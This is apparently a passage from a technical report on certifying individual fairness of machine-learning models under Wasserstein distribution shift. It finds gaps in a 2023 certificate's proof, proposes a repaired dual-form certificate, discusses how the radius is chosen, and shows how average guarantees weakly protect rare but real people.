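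The slower training produced very small global violations. On Adult, a network with 100 hidden neurons took nine hours to train and had a certified global violation of 0.00072 at a similarity tolerance of 0.2. The same network trained with SenSR had 0.042. The smaller figure is weaker evidence than it seems that a model can be fair to everybody, realistic or not, because it limits the output so tightly. Moving 4 units through continuous features such as age and working hours takes 20 steps of 0.2, so it can change the output by at most 20 × 0.00072 ≈ 0.014. Either the network hardly uses those features, or it squeezes its outputs into a narrow band. A bank could still rank applicants within that band and approve those above a threshold, in which case tiny differences in output would decide who gets a loan, and similar applicants could get different decisions.

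### Three gaps in the proof

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that claims of "guaranteed" robustness can create risks when users expect more than the certificates deliver. The three checks below therefore examine whether the 2023 certificate always lies above the true violation. They are original to this report, and readers can repeat the arithmetic.

The certificate accounts only for moving whole people, although the Wasserstein ball also allows a person's weight to be split between places. For the step at 1 with a single recorded person at 0, the enlarged box reaches only 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. The output is constant within that box, so the certificate is 0, but the true worst average is 0.105.

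The appendix to the 2023 paper gives two arguments that the budget covers the whole ball. The first assumes that the altered population also consists of n equally weighted people, which excludes splitting. The second relies on the theorem about the distances rᵢ, which the population with 1% of its members at 5 showed to be false.

More recorded people make the problem smaller. If all of them are at 0, the best the auditor can do with whole people is:

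| Recorded people | People she can move to 0.95 | Average violation | Shortfall | 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 0.105 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

The shortfall stays within the earlier limit of 1/n, so adding 1/n to the certificate closes this gap.

The upper number is a certificate only if the method finds the division of the radius among individuals that maximizes the average bound, since any other division may give too low a value. Wicker and colleagues argue that each person's bound rises with φᵢ, that the average is therefore quasi-convex, and that known algorithms will find the maximum. A function is quasi-convex if its value between two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. A sum of rising functions of one variable need not be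 quasi-convex, even though each function is.

For example, suppose two people each have a bound of √φ and their moves add up to 0.2. The average bound is 0.22 if one person makes the whole move and 0.32 if they split it equally. The value in the middle exceeds both ends, so the average isn't quasi-convex. Even if it were, the convergence results that the paper cites are for minimizing a quasi-convex function, and here the task is to maximize.

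A hill-climbing search can stop well below the maximum. Suppose Ivo's bound stays at 0 until φ = 0.19 and then rises steeply to 0.5 at φ = 0.2, while Jana's bound equals φ. Starting from an equal split, a small increase in Ivo's share leaves his bound at 0, so the search gives the whole 0.2 to Jana and returns an average of 0.1. Giving it all to Ivo would have returned 0.25.

Wicker and colleagues tested their search on 15 combinations of dataset and training method, each with 50 people. In six combinations, it returned less than their numerical optimum, by up to 0.033 on values that averaged about 0.3. They consider errors of around 0.01 acceptable. A certificate has to be at least as large as the true value, so that tolerance would be reasonable only for an estimate. The rough intervals probably leave enough slack to cover such errors, though the proof can't rely on that.

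The reference values are doubtful. Trying all 500 distances for each of 50 people would involve about 10¹³⁵ combinations, so the exhaustive search in the appendix must have used an unexplained shortcut. In one case, the gradient search also found a value 0.113 above the supposed optimum. Grid spacing doesn't easily explain this difference, which suggests that either the reference value was too low or the gradient search exceeded its budget.

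The certificate adds δ, a fair-metric distance, to φ, an ordinary distance, which works only if the box of size δ + φ is wide enough for both. Suppose there is one feature and the fair metric doubles ordinary differences, so people within δ = 0.05 differ by at most 0.025. When φ = 0.1, the box has size 0.15 in the fair metric, so it extends only 0.075 in each direction in ordinary distance. The auditor can move everyone by 0.1, which takes them outside the box. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 at exactly 0.1, the certificate is 0 although the true worst average is 1.

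SenSR's metric causes a more serious problem. It is built from a projection matrix that removes any movement along the sensitive directions and keeps the rest. Such a matrix has no inverse, but the appendix to the 2023 paper, which calls it S, puts its inverse into the distance formula. Yurochkin and colleagues, and later Benussi and colleagues, use the matrix itself.

Software has to fill this gap somehow, and the choice matters. Suppose the features are sex and income, and sex is the only sensitive direction, so S has 0 and 1 on its diagonal. One workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts S where possible and leaves the zero as it is. Another is to add a small number to the diagonal before inverting. With δ = 0.05, the results are:

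| Version | Distance between a man and an otherwise identical woman | Values of sex that the box should or does contain |
|---|---|---|
| SenSR's metric | 0 | should contain both sexes |
| S with a pseudo-inverse | 0 | contains only the recorded sex |
| S plus 0.0001, then inverted | 100 | contains only values within 0.0005 of the recorded sex |

The pseudo-inverse gives the right metric but the wrong box, because the width formula holds an attribute fixed when its entry in S is 0, although that attribute should be free to change. Adding a small number gives a box that fits its metric, but under that metric sex becomes the most important difference between two people. In both cases, a model that approves every man and rejects every woman gets a certificate of 0, although its true violation is 1. The same reversal occurs with a weighted metric if a developer follows the paper's suggestion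 to put the weights on the diagonal of S, because a weight of zero then produces a box of width zero.

The experiments used SenSR's metric. If the software followed the formulas as printed, its certificates provide little information about how the models treat men and women who are otherwise alike.

A correct box must cover the full range of every feature that a sensitive direction changes. If the learned direction for sex combines the husband, wife and working-hours columns, the box must span all three ranges, and the intervals soon become too wide to be useful. Benussi and colleagues also use a box, but tilt it to line up with the sensitive directions. The three features can then change by large amounts only in the proportions that the learned direction sets.

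### A certificate that holds

The dual form in the theorem of Ehyaei and colleagues suggests a repair. Choose any price λ ≥ 0 and calculate

C(λ) = λγ^p + the average over recorded people of the largest value of [B(xᵢ, δ + φ) − λφ^p] over φ ≥ 0.

As long as the two distances are compatible, C(λ) is a valid certificate for every choice of λ. To see why, take any population in the ball and a plan that produces it. If the plan moves some of person i's weight a distance φ, the local violation at the new location is at most B(xᵢ, δ + φ), which is at most λφ^p plus the bracket's largest value for person i. Averaged over the whole plan, the λφ^p terms come to at most λγ^p, and the largest bracket values give the average in the formula.

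The argument covers people whose weight is split, because it applies to each piece of weight separately. It also removes the need to find the best allocation across people, so a developer can try many values of λ and keep the lowest result.

For the step at 1, with γ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and p = 1, B is 0 until φ = 0.95 and 1 from there on. With λ = 1/0.95, the bracket is 0 at φ = 0 and 1 − 0.95/0.95 = 0 at φ = 0.95. It is never higher elsewhere, so C(λ) = 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.105, which equals the true value. The original certificate gave 0 when there was one recorded person. With λ = 2, the repaired certificate is 0.2, which is looser but still valid. For Gina and Hugo, λ = 0.8 gives 0.08 + (0.08 + 0.04)/2 = 0.14, the same as before.

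The developer still has to maximize the bracket for each person, but over only one variable. Because B can't exceed 1, the search can stop where λφ^p reaches 1. The developer can divide that range into short intervals and, in each one, subtract the penalty at the near end from the value of B at the far end. This can only overstate the maximum. With intervals of 0.01 and λ = 1/0.94, the certificate for the step is 0.106. For 1,000 people and 100 intervals each, the method takes 100,000 interval calculations, whose results can be reused for every value of λ.

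If the fair metric and the ordinary distance don't match, the box needs an allowance for each. Let hᵢ be the most that feature i can change within a fair distance of 1. A half-width of hᵢδ + φ leaves room for both the move and the comparison person. In the example where the fair metric doubles differences, this gives 0.025 + 0.1 = 0.125, so the box now contains the jump at 0.1. For a sensitive feature, hᵢ is infinite, so the developer has to limit the box to the feature's allowed range and restrict the definition to people within that range.

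The repair leaves the boxes as loose as before. Covering the area around each person with many small boxes would help, because only people close to one another would be compared, but the number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

### From recorded people to the true population

The ball so far is centred on n recorded people, who are a sample. Wicker and colleagues try to control the resulting error by invoking Chernoff's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent quantities is likely to be from its expected value. But their certificate isn't an average of independent quantities, because the n people share one budget and moving one person further leaves less for the others.

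The inequality does apply to the repaired certificate, because once λ is fixed, each person's term depends on that person alone and lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 95%, C(λ) plus a margin of √(ln 20/(2n)) covers every population within γ of the true one. If the developer takes the best of 100 values of λ, she needs a larger margin, √(ln 2,000/(2n)), to allow for the choice.

| Recorded people | Margin, λ fixed in advance | Margin, best of 100 values |
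|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.062 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| 45,000 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

With λ fixed in advance, 1,000 people and a violation bound ε of 0.05, a model passes only if its certificate is 0.011 or lower. The margin for 45,000 people is far smaller than the 4.5 term in SenSeI's error bound, but SenSeI's bound holds for every model in a family at once, including one that the developer chose by looking at the data. The margins in the table require people the developer did not use in training, and they assume that these people are an independent sample of the true population.

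### Building the guarantee into training

An ordinary network often has wide output intervals even where it behaves fairly, so Wicker and colleagues also use their bounds during training. They add one of three penalties to the usual loss: the interval bound at the recorded people, the upper bound over the whole ball, or the lower bound from the gradient search. Penalizing an upper bound pushes the network towards weights that give narrow intervals, which makes it easier to certify afterwards. But any fault in the box also affects training. For example, if the box holds sex fixed, the penalty does nothing to reduce the network's use of sex.

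In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun instead guarantee fairness by starting with a provably fair network and allowing only updates that keep it fair. A network whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same answer, but it can hardly learn, so they suggest setting each weight at random to plus or minus a tiny number such as e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005. An existing verifier then checks this initial network, which is much easier than checking an accurate one because it doesn't need to be useful yet. During training, they protect the sensitive attribute with randomised response, a survey technique in which people sometimes answer at random so that no single answer reveals the truth. They prove that the updates preserve fairness, so the final network needs no verification, and they report that the method is much faster than training that runs a verifier throughout.

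Their guarantee is global, so it covers the three-year-old billionaire without a search for such a person. But it requires equal treatment only for people who are identical apart from their sensitive attributes. A developer can meet that requirement exactly by deleting the sensitive columns before training, which leaves proxies such as the husband and wife columns in place. Benussi and colleagues certified networks trained this way. At a similarity tolerance of 0.25, every network had a certified global violation above 0.5, which is enough to put two similar people on opposite sides of a decision.

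## What the radius changes and how it is chosen

A model can pass at a small radius and fail at a larger one. Let A(γ) be the worst average local violation over the ball of radius γ. If D gives every change a positive distance, the ball at γ = 0 contains only the recorded population, so A(0) is that population's average local violation. A larger ball includes everything in a smaller one, so A(γ) never falls as γ grows. Once the radius is large enough for the auditor to move everybody to the input with the largest local violation, A(γ) equals the global violation and stays there.

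The curve levels off at the radius (average of D^p)^(1/p), where D is each recorded person's distance from the nearest such input. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2023) uses the term "critical radius" for the radius at which the transport limit stops mattering. Beyond it, the best penalty rate λ in the dual form is 0. Capping the worst average then caps the violation at every input, including unrealistic ones such as the three-year-old billionaire, so distributional individual fairness becomes global individual fairness.

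### The shape of the curve

Between those two ends, the curve is concave in γ^p, so when it is plotted against γ^p, a straight line between any two of its points never rises above it. Take p = 1, and suppose the worst populations at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.3 have average violations of 0.04 and 0.08. The auditor can split everyone's weight in half, moving one half as in the first population and the other half as in the second. Her transport cost is then at most 0.2 and the average violation is 0.06, so A(0.2) is at least 0.06. For other values of p, the same split averages the values of γ^p, so the curve is concave in γ^p but not always in γ.

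The auditor gets diminishing returns because she makes the most rewarding moves first. Taskesen and colleagues show this for group fairness and a yes-or-no classifier, when she can't change labels or sensitive attributes. Her task is then a continuous knapsack problem, in which each person has a gain and a transport cost. She moves people in order of gain per unit of cost, highest first, until her budget runs out.

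Concavity lets a developer extend a certificate to larger radii without further computation. If γ₂ is larger than γ₁, then A(γ₂) is at most (γ₂/γ₁)^p times A(γ₁). A model with a valid certificate of 0.03 at γ = 0.1 therefore has a worst average of at most 0.06 at γ = 0.2 if p = 1, and at most 0.12 if p = 2.

The repaired certificate C(λ) gives tighter bounds with almost no extra computation. For a fixed λ, it is a constant plus λγ^p, so its graph against γ^p is a straight line. Once a developer has the constants for a range of λ values, she can take the lowest line at each radius and publish the whole curve.

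### An outlier region five units away

Suppose the local violation is 0.02 for ordinary people and 1 in a region of unrealistic people, which is 5 units from every recorded person. The auditor can put a share (γ/5)^p of the population there, so up to γ = 5 the worst average is

A(γ) = 0.02 + 0.98 × (γ/5)^p.

| Radius γ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.0204 |
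| 0.4 | 0.098 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.059 |
| 2.5 | 0.510 | 0.265 |
| 5 or more | 1 | 1 |

With a violation bound ε of 0.05, this model passes at radii up to about 0.15 for p = 1 and 0.87 for p = 2. Its treatment of ordinary people is the same in every row. At p = 1 and γ = 0.4, about four-fifths of the worst average comes from people who will never apply.

The radius can also determine whether unrealistic people affect the result. In the earlier example with plausible applicants 0.5 units away (violation 0.3) and a child 5 units away (violation 0.9), the child has no influence up to γ = 0.5. Beyond that radius, any further increase comes from the child, and at p = 1 the slope of the curve drops from 0.6 to about 0.13.

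A developer can sometimes bound the effect of the radius without knowing where the bad regions are. If the local violation changes by at most k per unit of distance, a result in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* implies that A(γ) is at most A(0) + kγ. With k = 0.1, a radius of 0.1 adds at most 0.01. For convex losses on an unbounded space with p = 1, *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* proves that the worst case equals the sample average plus a constant times the radius. This worst case grows without limit as the radius increases, whereas a local violation can't exceed 1.

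The curve can be very steep near zero when the model makes yes-or-no decisions. *From Fragile to Certified* analyses the worst gap between groups for such models. If an empty margin separates the people from the decision threshold, the worst gap grows in proportion to γ^p. Without a margin, it grows like γ^(p/(p+1)), which at p = 1 is the square root of γ.

To see where the square root comes from, suppose that each band of width 0.01 next to the threshold holds 1% of the population. Moving everyone within a distance s across the threshold moves a share s of the population, and the average distance moved, taken over the whole population, is s²/2. A radius of γ is therefore enough to move a share √(2γ), which is 45% at γ = 0.1, 14% at γ = 0.01 and 1.4% at γ = 0.0001. The average local violation behaves the same way, because people just outside the band where V(x) = 1 need only a very short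 move to enter it. The choice between two tiny radii therefore matters for these models.

### Five ways to train the same network

Wicker and colleagues' main experiment compares five training methods at δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, measured on 1,000 test people. Each network has two layers of 256 hidden neurons, and sex is the protected attribute. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, built the three prediction tasks from US census surveys:

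- **Income:** whether a working person over 16 earns more than $50,000 a year.
- **Employ:** whether a person aged 16 to 90 has a job.
- **Coverage:** whether a person under 65 with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance.

Besides SenSR, the experiment includes unawareness and the three training penalties introduced earlier. Unawareness deletes the sex column. Local training (called F-IBP in the paper) penalizes the interval bound at the recorded people, which corresponds to γ = 0. L-DIF penalizes the lower bound from the gradient search, and U-DIF penalizes the certificate.

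The table gives three measures of violation for each network: the average interval bound over the people in the test set, the largest such average among real populations from other places or times, and the certificate for the whole ball.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Test people | Worst real shift | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unawareness | 0.820 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
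| Income | SenSR | 0.782 | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.995 |
| Income | Local | 0.771 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.130 |
| Income | L-DIF | 0.763 | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.095 |
| Income | U-DIF | 0.725 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.042 |
| Employ | Unawareness | 0.809 | 0.891 | 0.906 | 0.999 |
| Employ | SenSR | 0.743 | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.639 |
| Employ | Local | 0.743 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.178 |
| Employ | L-DIF | 0.738 | 0.025 | 0.051 | 0.091 |
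| Employ | U-DIF | 0.724 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.067 |
| Coverage | Unawareness | 0.721 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coverage | SenSR | 0.709 | 0.538 | 0.865 | 0.899 |
| Coverage | Local | 0.699 | 0.162 | 0.253 | 0.288 |
| Coverage | L-DIF | 0.698 | 0.101 | 0.128 | 0.136 |
| Coverage | U-DIF | 0.681 | 0.000 | 0.042 | 0.071 |

On Income, the certificate falls from 1.000 with unawareness to 0.042 with U-DIF, while accuracy falls from 0.820 to 0.725. This drop overstates the gain in fairness by an unknown amount. All three violation columns are interval bounds, and a bound of 1.000 proves nothing about the network. The penalties both make networks fairer and narrow their intervals, and these numbers don't separate the two effects. The doubts about the certificate's proof, and about how its boxes treat sex, apply to every row.

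Most of the improvement comes from local training, which doesn't use the ball. On Employ, local training matches SenSR's accuracy and has a certificate of 0.178, compared with SenSR's 0.639. Moving from local training to L-DIF sacrifices little accuracy. On Coverage, it cuts the certificate from 0.288 to 0.136 and lowers accuracy by only 0.001. U-DIF reduces accuracy more, by a further 3.8 percentage points on Income.

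It is less clear that the ball caused the gains of L-DIF and U-DIF. Each method multiplies its penalty by a weight that the developer chooses, and local training with a larger weight might have reached the same certificates. The training radius also seems to have been smaller than the testing radius, since an appendix by Wicker and colleagues lists δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.025 for its base models.

A constant model is a useful comparison because its violation is exactly 0, but its accuracy depends on the population. In California's 2018 data, it would be right for about 58.9% of people on Income, 57.0% on Employ and 63.1% on Coverage, according to class counts in *LLM-Select* (2024), a paper on choosing features with language models. Relative to these baselines, unawareness gains 23, 24 and 9 percentage points of accuracy, and U-DIF gains 14, 15 and 5. If the test people had the same class proportions,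 U-DIF lost roughly 40% of unawareness's gain over the constant model.

Ding and colleagues report that a constant model, which gives everybody the same answer, has nationwide accuracies of 63.1%, 56.7% and 70.2%. With that mix of people, all three penalized networks on Coverage would be less accurate than the constant model.

The certificates suggest why accuracy suffers. If p = 1 and the method found the true maximum of its bound, the auditor could have picked any 105 of the 1,000 people and enlarged their boxes from 0.05 to 1. U-DIF's certificate of 0.042 on Income would then imply that the output varies by at most 0.042/0.105 = 0.40, averaged over those 105 people, within boxes twenty times as wide as the similarity tolerance. The network has to be fairly flat over large regions, including between applicants whose differences would justify different scores. Some of the lost accuracy therefore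 comes from the loose bound rather than from fairness. How much of the loss comes from unrealistic people in those boxes is unknown.

Wicker and colleagues also tested whether individually fair training improves group fairness and found mixed results, as one would expect. A model can treat similar men and women alike and still approve more men if the groups differ in hours worked or occupation.

### From California to other states

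The radius of 0.1 in that experiment is a default. To find radii that match real differences, Wicker and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the recorded populations of pairs of US states. This gave a radius of 0.15 for Employ and 0.4 for Coverage. They calculated bounds at these radii for models trained on Californian data and compared those bounds with the average interval bounds for people in other states.

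They report that the lower bound from the gradient search closely tracked the worst state, and that the certificate was higher but reasonably tight, especially for networks trained with the distributional penalties. An appendix also tests shifts between years.

These tests are a useful check on the software but weak evidence that the certificate is tight. The values for the other states are also interval bounds, so they may be well above the true violations. If a state is inside the ball, the certificate should exceed its value almost automatically because of how the method enlarges the boxes. A better test would search each state for pairs of similar people whom the network treats differently, and compare those differences in treatment with the certificate.

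Wicker and colleagues are also unclear about how they chose the radius. They call 0.15 and 0.4 worst-case values in one place, but they also say they certified at the upper quartile of the distances. If they used the quartile, a quarter of the pairs of states are further apart than the radius, and the guarantee may not hold for a developer who moves between two such states.

Most of the certificates in the table would be much weaker at these radii. At p = 1, by concavity, U-DIF's 0.067 on Employ gives an upper bound of about 0.10 at γ = 0.15, and its 0.071 on Coverage gives one of 0.28 at γ = 0.4. A direct calculation could give lower figures, but it gets less precise as the radius grows. For a network with two layers of 16 neurons, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound approached ten as γ rose from 0.01 to 0.2.

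Ding and colleagues' experiments confirm that a move between states deserves this attention. When they trained a model on one state and tested it on another, accuracy and group fairness could change in either direction. Across years, group fairness was more stable than accuracy. A developer who has only followed her model over the years in one state may therefore underestimate the effect of moving it to another.

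### The units of the radius

Coverage and Employ use different features and filter people differently, and the distances depend on how the developer scales each feature. So a radius of 0.4 on Coverage and 0.15 on Employ doesn't mean that states differ more on Coverage.

Suppose the ages in a dataset run from 17 to 90, with a standard deviation of 15 years. One developer rescales this range to 0–1, and another divides ages by the standard deviation. Changing a 40-year-old into an otherwise identical three-year-old moves them 37/73 ≈ 0.51 units under the first scaling and 37/15 ≈ 2.5 units under the second. At p = 1 and γ = 0.1, the auditor can make this change to 20% of a population of 40-year-olds under the first scaling and 4% under the second.

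In the standard example of a three-year-old billionaire, the money matters far more than the age. If incomes have a standard deviation of $50,000, an income of a billion dollars is about 20,000 units away, and the auditor can give it to at most 0.0005% of the population. A three-year-old with an ordinary salary is just as impossible but about 8,000 times closer, so the billionaire is a poor guide to how much unrealistic people count.

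Multiplying every feature by the same factor has no effect on which populations are in the ball if the developer adjusts the radius to match, but rescaling one feature relative to another does. A developer who expects incomes to change but ages to stay the same can stretch the age scale, so that changes in age use up more of the radius.

In an extreme case, the choice of distance can remove the radius's influence on a decision. *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) studies investors who protect themselves against a ball of possible returns. This protection adds a penalty equal to the radius times a measure of the portfolio's size. Under one choice of distance, that measure is the sum of the portfolio's weights, which is always 1. Every portfolio then gets the same penalty, so the radius doesn't affect which portfolio the investor chooses.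 A developer comparing models should check for the same problem, since a radius that adds an equal amount to every model's score doesn't change how the models rank.

### Radii from observed differences

Measuring distances between known populations, as Wicker and colleagues did, gives a radius that is already in the right units. This method requires data from several populations, and the new population must not be much more unusual than those.

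Sampling noise inflates these measurements. Even two samples from the same state are some distance apart, and that distance can be large when the data has many features. A developer can estimate the noise by splitting her Californian data in half at random and measuring the distance between the halves. If the halves are 0.1 apart, and samples of that size from California and North Carolina are 0.15 apart, much of the 0.15 may be noise.

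A measured distance also leaves out the direction of the change. Two states might be 0.4 apart because everybody in one has a slightly higher income. At p = 1, a ball of that radius around one state also contains populations made by moving 8% of its members 5 units, even into a region where neither state has anyone.

### Radii from statistics

Another approach sets the radius to allow for having only a sample. Mathematicians have worked out how large the radius must be for a ball around the recorded people to contain the true population with, say, 95% probability, given enough data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) calls this radius universal and safe but not necessarily tight, and notes that it can be pessimistic in high dimensions. The radius depends on the sample size, the confidence level, the number of dimensions and how heavy the tails of the distribution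 are, but not on the structure of the actual data.

At p = 1 and with d > 2 features, the required radius shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of people in the data. Cutting it from 0.4 to 0.1 takes about 4^d times as many people. Ding and colleagues' Income task has 10 features, so the factor is about a million, and a developer with 1,000 records would need a billion. For their Coverage task, which has 19 features, the factor is about 270 billion. These figures are too high when features are correlated, because correlation reduces the effective number of dimensions, but a ball of radius 0.1 around 1,000 people still may not contain even the population they came from.

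This radius also covers only sampling error. If the developer will use the model in another state, they have to add the distance between the two states' true populations to the radius. In high dimensions, the resulting radius may be so large that unrealistic people dominate the worst case.

A guarantee about the average violation only requires the worst average in the ball to be at least as high as the true average, so the ball doesn't have to contain the true population. *From Fragile to Certified* proves such a guarantee for group fairness, provided the radius exceeds α/√n. The constant α depends on the model family and the confidence level, and the theorem gives no numerical value for it. The square root is still much better, because cutting the radius by a factor of four takes 16 times as many people, however many features there are. The sampling margins for the repaired certificate shrink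 at the same rate, also regardless of the number of features.

### Current audits of group fairness

*From Fragile to Certified* also shows what a small radius can achieve in practice. Its audit calculates each person's distance from the decision boundary, then solves the knapsack problem described above to find the worst gap between groups.

The paper first shows the problem that a radius is meant to solve. On eight datasets, including Adult and a newer census-based income task, it measured group fairness 10,000 times on samples of 1,000 people. The results varied widely from sample to sample, even when the model stayed the same.

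A second experiment used HELOC, a dataset of applications for home equity credit. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants, trained a classifier, and compared three numbers: the group gap in the sample, the worst gap in a ball of radius 0.01 at p = 2, and the gap in the full dataset. Over 10,000 repetitions, the worst gap in the ball usually exceeded the gap in the full dataset, so it worked as a safe estimate. A radius of 0.01 could be enough because the worst gap rises steeply when the radius is near zero. At p = 2 without a margin, the worst gap grows like γ^(2/3), and 0.01^(2/3) is about 0.046.

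The experiment tests protection against sampling error, since the samples and the full dataset describe the same applicants. It does not show what radius a lender would need to cover applicants in another state.

A developer also cannot reuse this radius for individual fairness. If a group makes up 5% of the population, moving 1% of the population from that group across the boundary changes the group's approval rate by 20 percentage points. The same 1% can change the average local violation by at most 0.01. The worst group gap is therefore far more sensitive to small radii than the average local violation is, particularly when one group is small.

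### Validation and judgement

Many developers treat the radius as a setting to tune. Taskesen and colleagues used held-out data to choose among 50 values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.00005 to 0.5. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* lists alternatives to the pessimistic statistical radius, including cross-validation and the bootstrap, which resamples the recorded data.

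Tuning the radius is reasonable for training, where the goal is a model that performs well, but not for certification. Held-out data from California can show which radius gives the best model for California, but it contains no information about North Carolina. A developer who tunes the certificate's radius also has an incentive to pick the largest one at which her model passes. The certificate then describes the model's limits rather than the populations it will be used on.

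*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) suggests a reference value from conformal prediction as a starting point for the radius. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a threshold that a new error will exceed only with a chosen probability. The paper warns that the reference value is not generally a certified radius, because conformal prediction controls one quantile of the errors and doesn't ensure that the true distribution is in the ball.

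*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* proposes learning the centre of the ball as well as its radius, and extends the dual form to centres that weight people unequally. This could help with the move to North Carolina. If the developer knows that state's age distribution from a census, she can reweight her Californian records to match it and centre the ball on the reweighted records. In the earlier example of two clusters of applicants, covering a change from a 50–50 split to 51–49 required a radius of 0.04 at p = 1, but reweighting the clusters would account for the change with a radius of zero. The radius then has to cover only the remaining differences, so it can be smaller, which leaves less room for unrealistic people.

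Wicker and colleagues say that in practice one would use domain knowledge to estimate γ. Few lenders have an intuition for Wasserstein distances, but they can list the changes they want to cover, and a developer can convert each one into a radius. At p = 1, for example, covering a new group that makes up 2% of applicants and is 5 units from the rest requires a radius of 0.1. The developer should fix the radius at or above the largest of these values before she sees the certificate.

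She should then look at the population that produces the worst average. If it consists of plausible applicants, the model needs more work. If it consists of impossible people, such as three-year-olds with salaries, she can exclude them from the support set or change the scale of the features. Either change deals with the impossible cases and keeps the protection she wanted, whereas shrinking the radius until the model passes would also remove real populations from the ball.

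## People who are rare but real

The three-year-old billionaire makes it easy to accept that a guarantee can give distant people little weight. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A guarantee need only cover people who may face the decision.
2. People far from the recorded data will never face it.
3. A guarantee that gives distant people little weight therefore loses little.

Premise 1 is reasonable for a lender. Premise 2 is true of the child but false of many adults. A Wasserstein ball treats the child and those adults alike because the weight it allows a person depends only on distance.

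### Why real people end up far from the data

Suppose each of three traits, such as a particular disability, recent migration and seasonal work, occurs in 5% of people, independently of the others. One person in 8,000 has all three. A file of 1,000 records probably contains nobody like that, but a lender with a million applicants will see about 125. If each trait has its own yes-or-no column, such a person is at least 1 unit away from everyone with a different combination. The impossible applicant who was half husband and half wife was 0.71 units from a real record. Ranking people by distance can therefore treat an impossible person as more relevant than a real one.

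Past decisions also keep people out of the data. A lender learns who repays only from the applicants it approved. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) describes a similar loop in welfare. An algorithm wrongly marks a few people as likely fraudsters, and the agencies that use it turn them away. Later algorithms learn from the people who did receive welfare, so the same few keep losing out. A certificate centred on such records gives the least weight to the people whom earlier decisions excluded. A talk at a workshop of W3C, the web standards body, adds that some people leave no digital traces, and that analysts sometimes mistake unusual people's data for noise and delete it.

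Collecting more data is of limited help to people who are rare but real. In *The AI Magnifying Mirror*, Treviranus uses "statistical discrimination" for the harm that statistical decision-making does to people far from the average. She distinguishes it from bias in the data because it would remain even if every group appeared in its true proportion. She argues that people with disabilities are usually "an N of 1", since they differ from each other as well as from everyone else and form no cluster that an analyst could measure. In Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026), Philippa Duell-Piening adds that disabled people can have good reasons to withhold information about themselves, and that a rare combination of traits can identify someone even after their name is removed.

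Even perfectly proportional data gives a tiny group a tiny weight, and so does any guarantee about an average. Treviranus also claims that a statistical system with such data would still decide against outliers. That is too strong, because a model with little data on unusual applicants may as easily be too generous to them as too harsh.

Some people whom a model serves badly are close to the data. Cen and Raghavan call them exceptions and list four causes: they may be under-represented, the model may be too simple for the pattern, the population may change, or the relevant facts may be missing from the file. In their example of missing facts, a computer science department admits graduate students by undergraduate subject and grades, and so overlooks applicants from other subjects who have relevant work experience. On file, such an applicant can be identical to one without that experience,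 so the distance between them is zero. Changing the radius of the Wasserstein ball does not help here, and neither does global individual fairness, because both approaches compare people only by what is in the file.

### What an average permits

If the average local violation is at most ε, then by Markov's inequality the share of people with a violation of τ or more is at most ε/τ. *SenSeI* contains a version of this bound for its own definition. With the certificate of 0.042 from the Income experiment, up to 8.4% of a population in the ball could have a violation of 0.5 or more. Among 100,000 applicants, that is up to 8,400 people whose output differs from a comparable person's by at least half the scale.

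For the recorded population, the limit is often tighter. The average interval bound for people in that network's test set was 0.002, so at most about 0.4% of them could have a violation that large. But an average over everybody doesn't show whether those few people all belong to one group.

To see how well the ball protects a particular group, suppose it makes up a share s of the recorded population and has an average violation v. Everyone else is at distance D from its members. At p = 1, the auditor can move a share γ/D of the population from outside the group to its members' positions, spread in the same proportions as the members themselves. People in those positions then make up s + γ/D of the population, so the overall average is at least (s + γ/D) · v. Since that can't exceed ε,

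v ≤ ε/(s + γ/D).

This assumes that there are enough people outside the group to move. With ε = 0.042 and γ = 0.1, the highest average violation a group can have is:

| Group's share | D = 0.5 | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.70 | no limit |
| 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.82 | no limit |
| Absent from the data | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.84 | no limit |

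"No limit" means every member could have a violation of 1. More unusual groups have weaker protection, and for small groups, protection depends far more on distance than on size. At distance 1, raising a group's share from zero to its true 0.1% lowers the limit by less than 0.01, which supports Treviranus's point about proportional data.

The ball still does better than a cap on the average over the records alone. With γ = 0, a cap of 0.042 does not limit the treatment of any group smaller than 4.2%. The ball limits the violation even for a group absent from the data, provided the group is less than γ/ε ≈ 2.4 units away.

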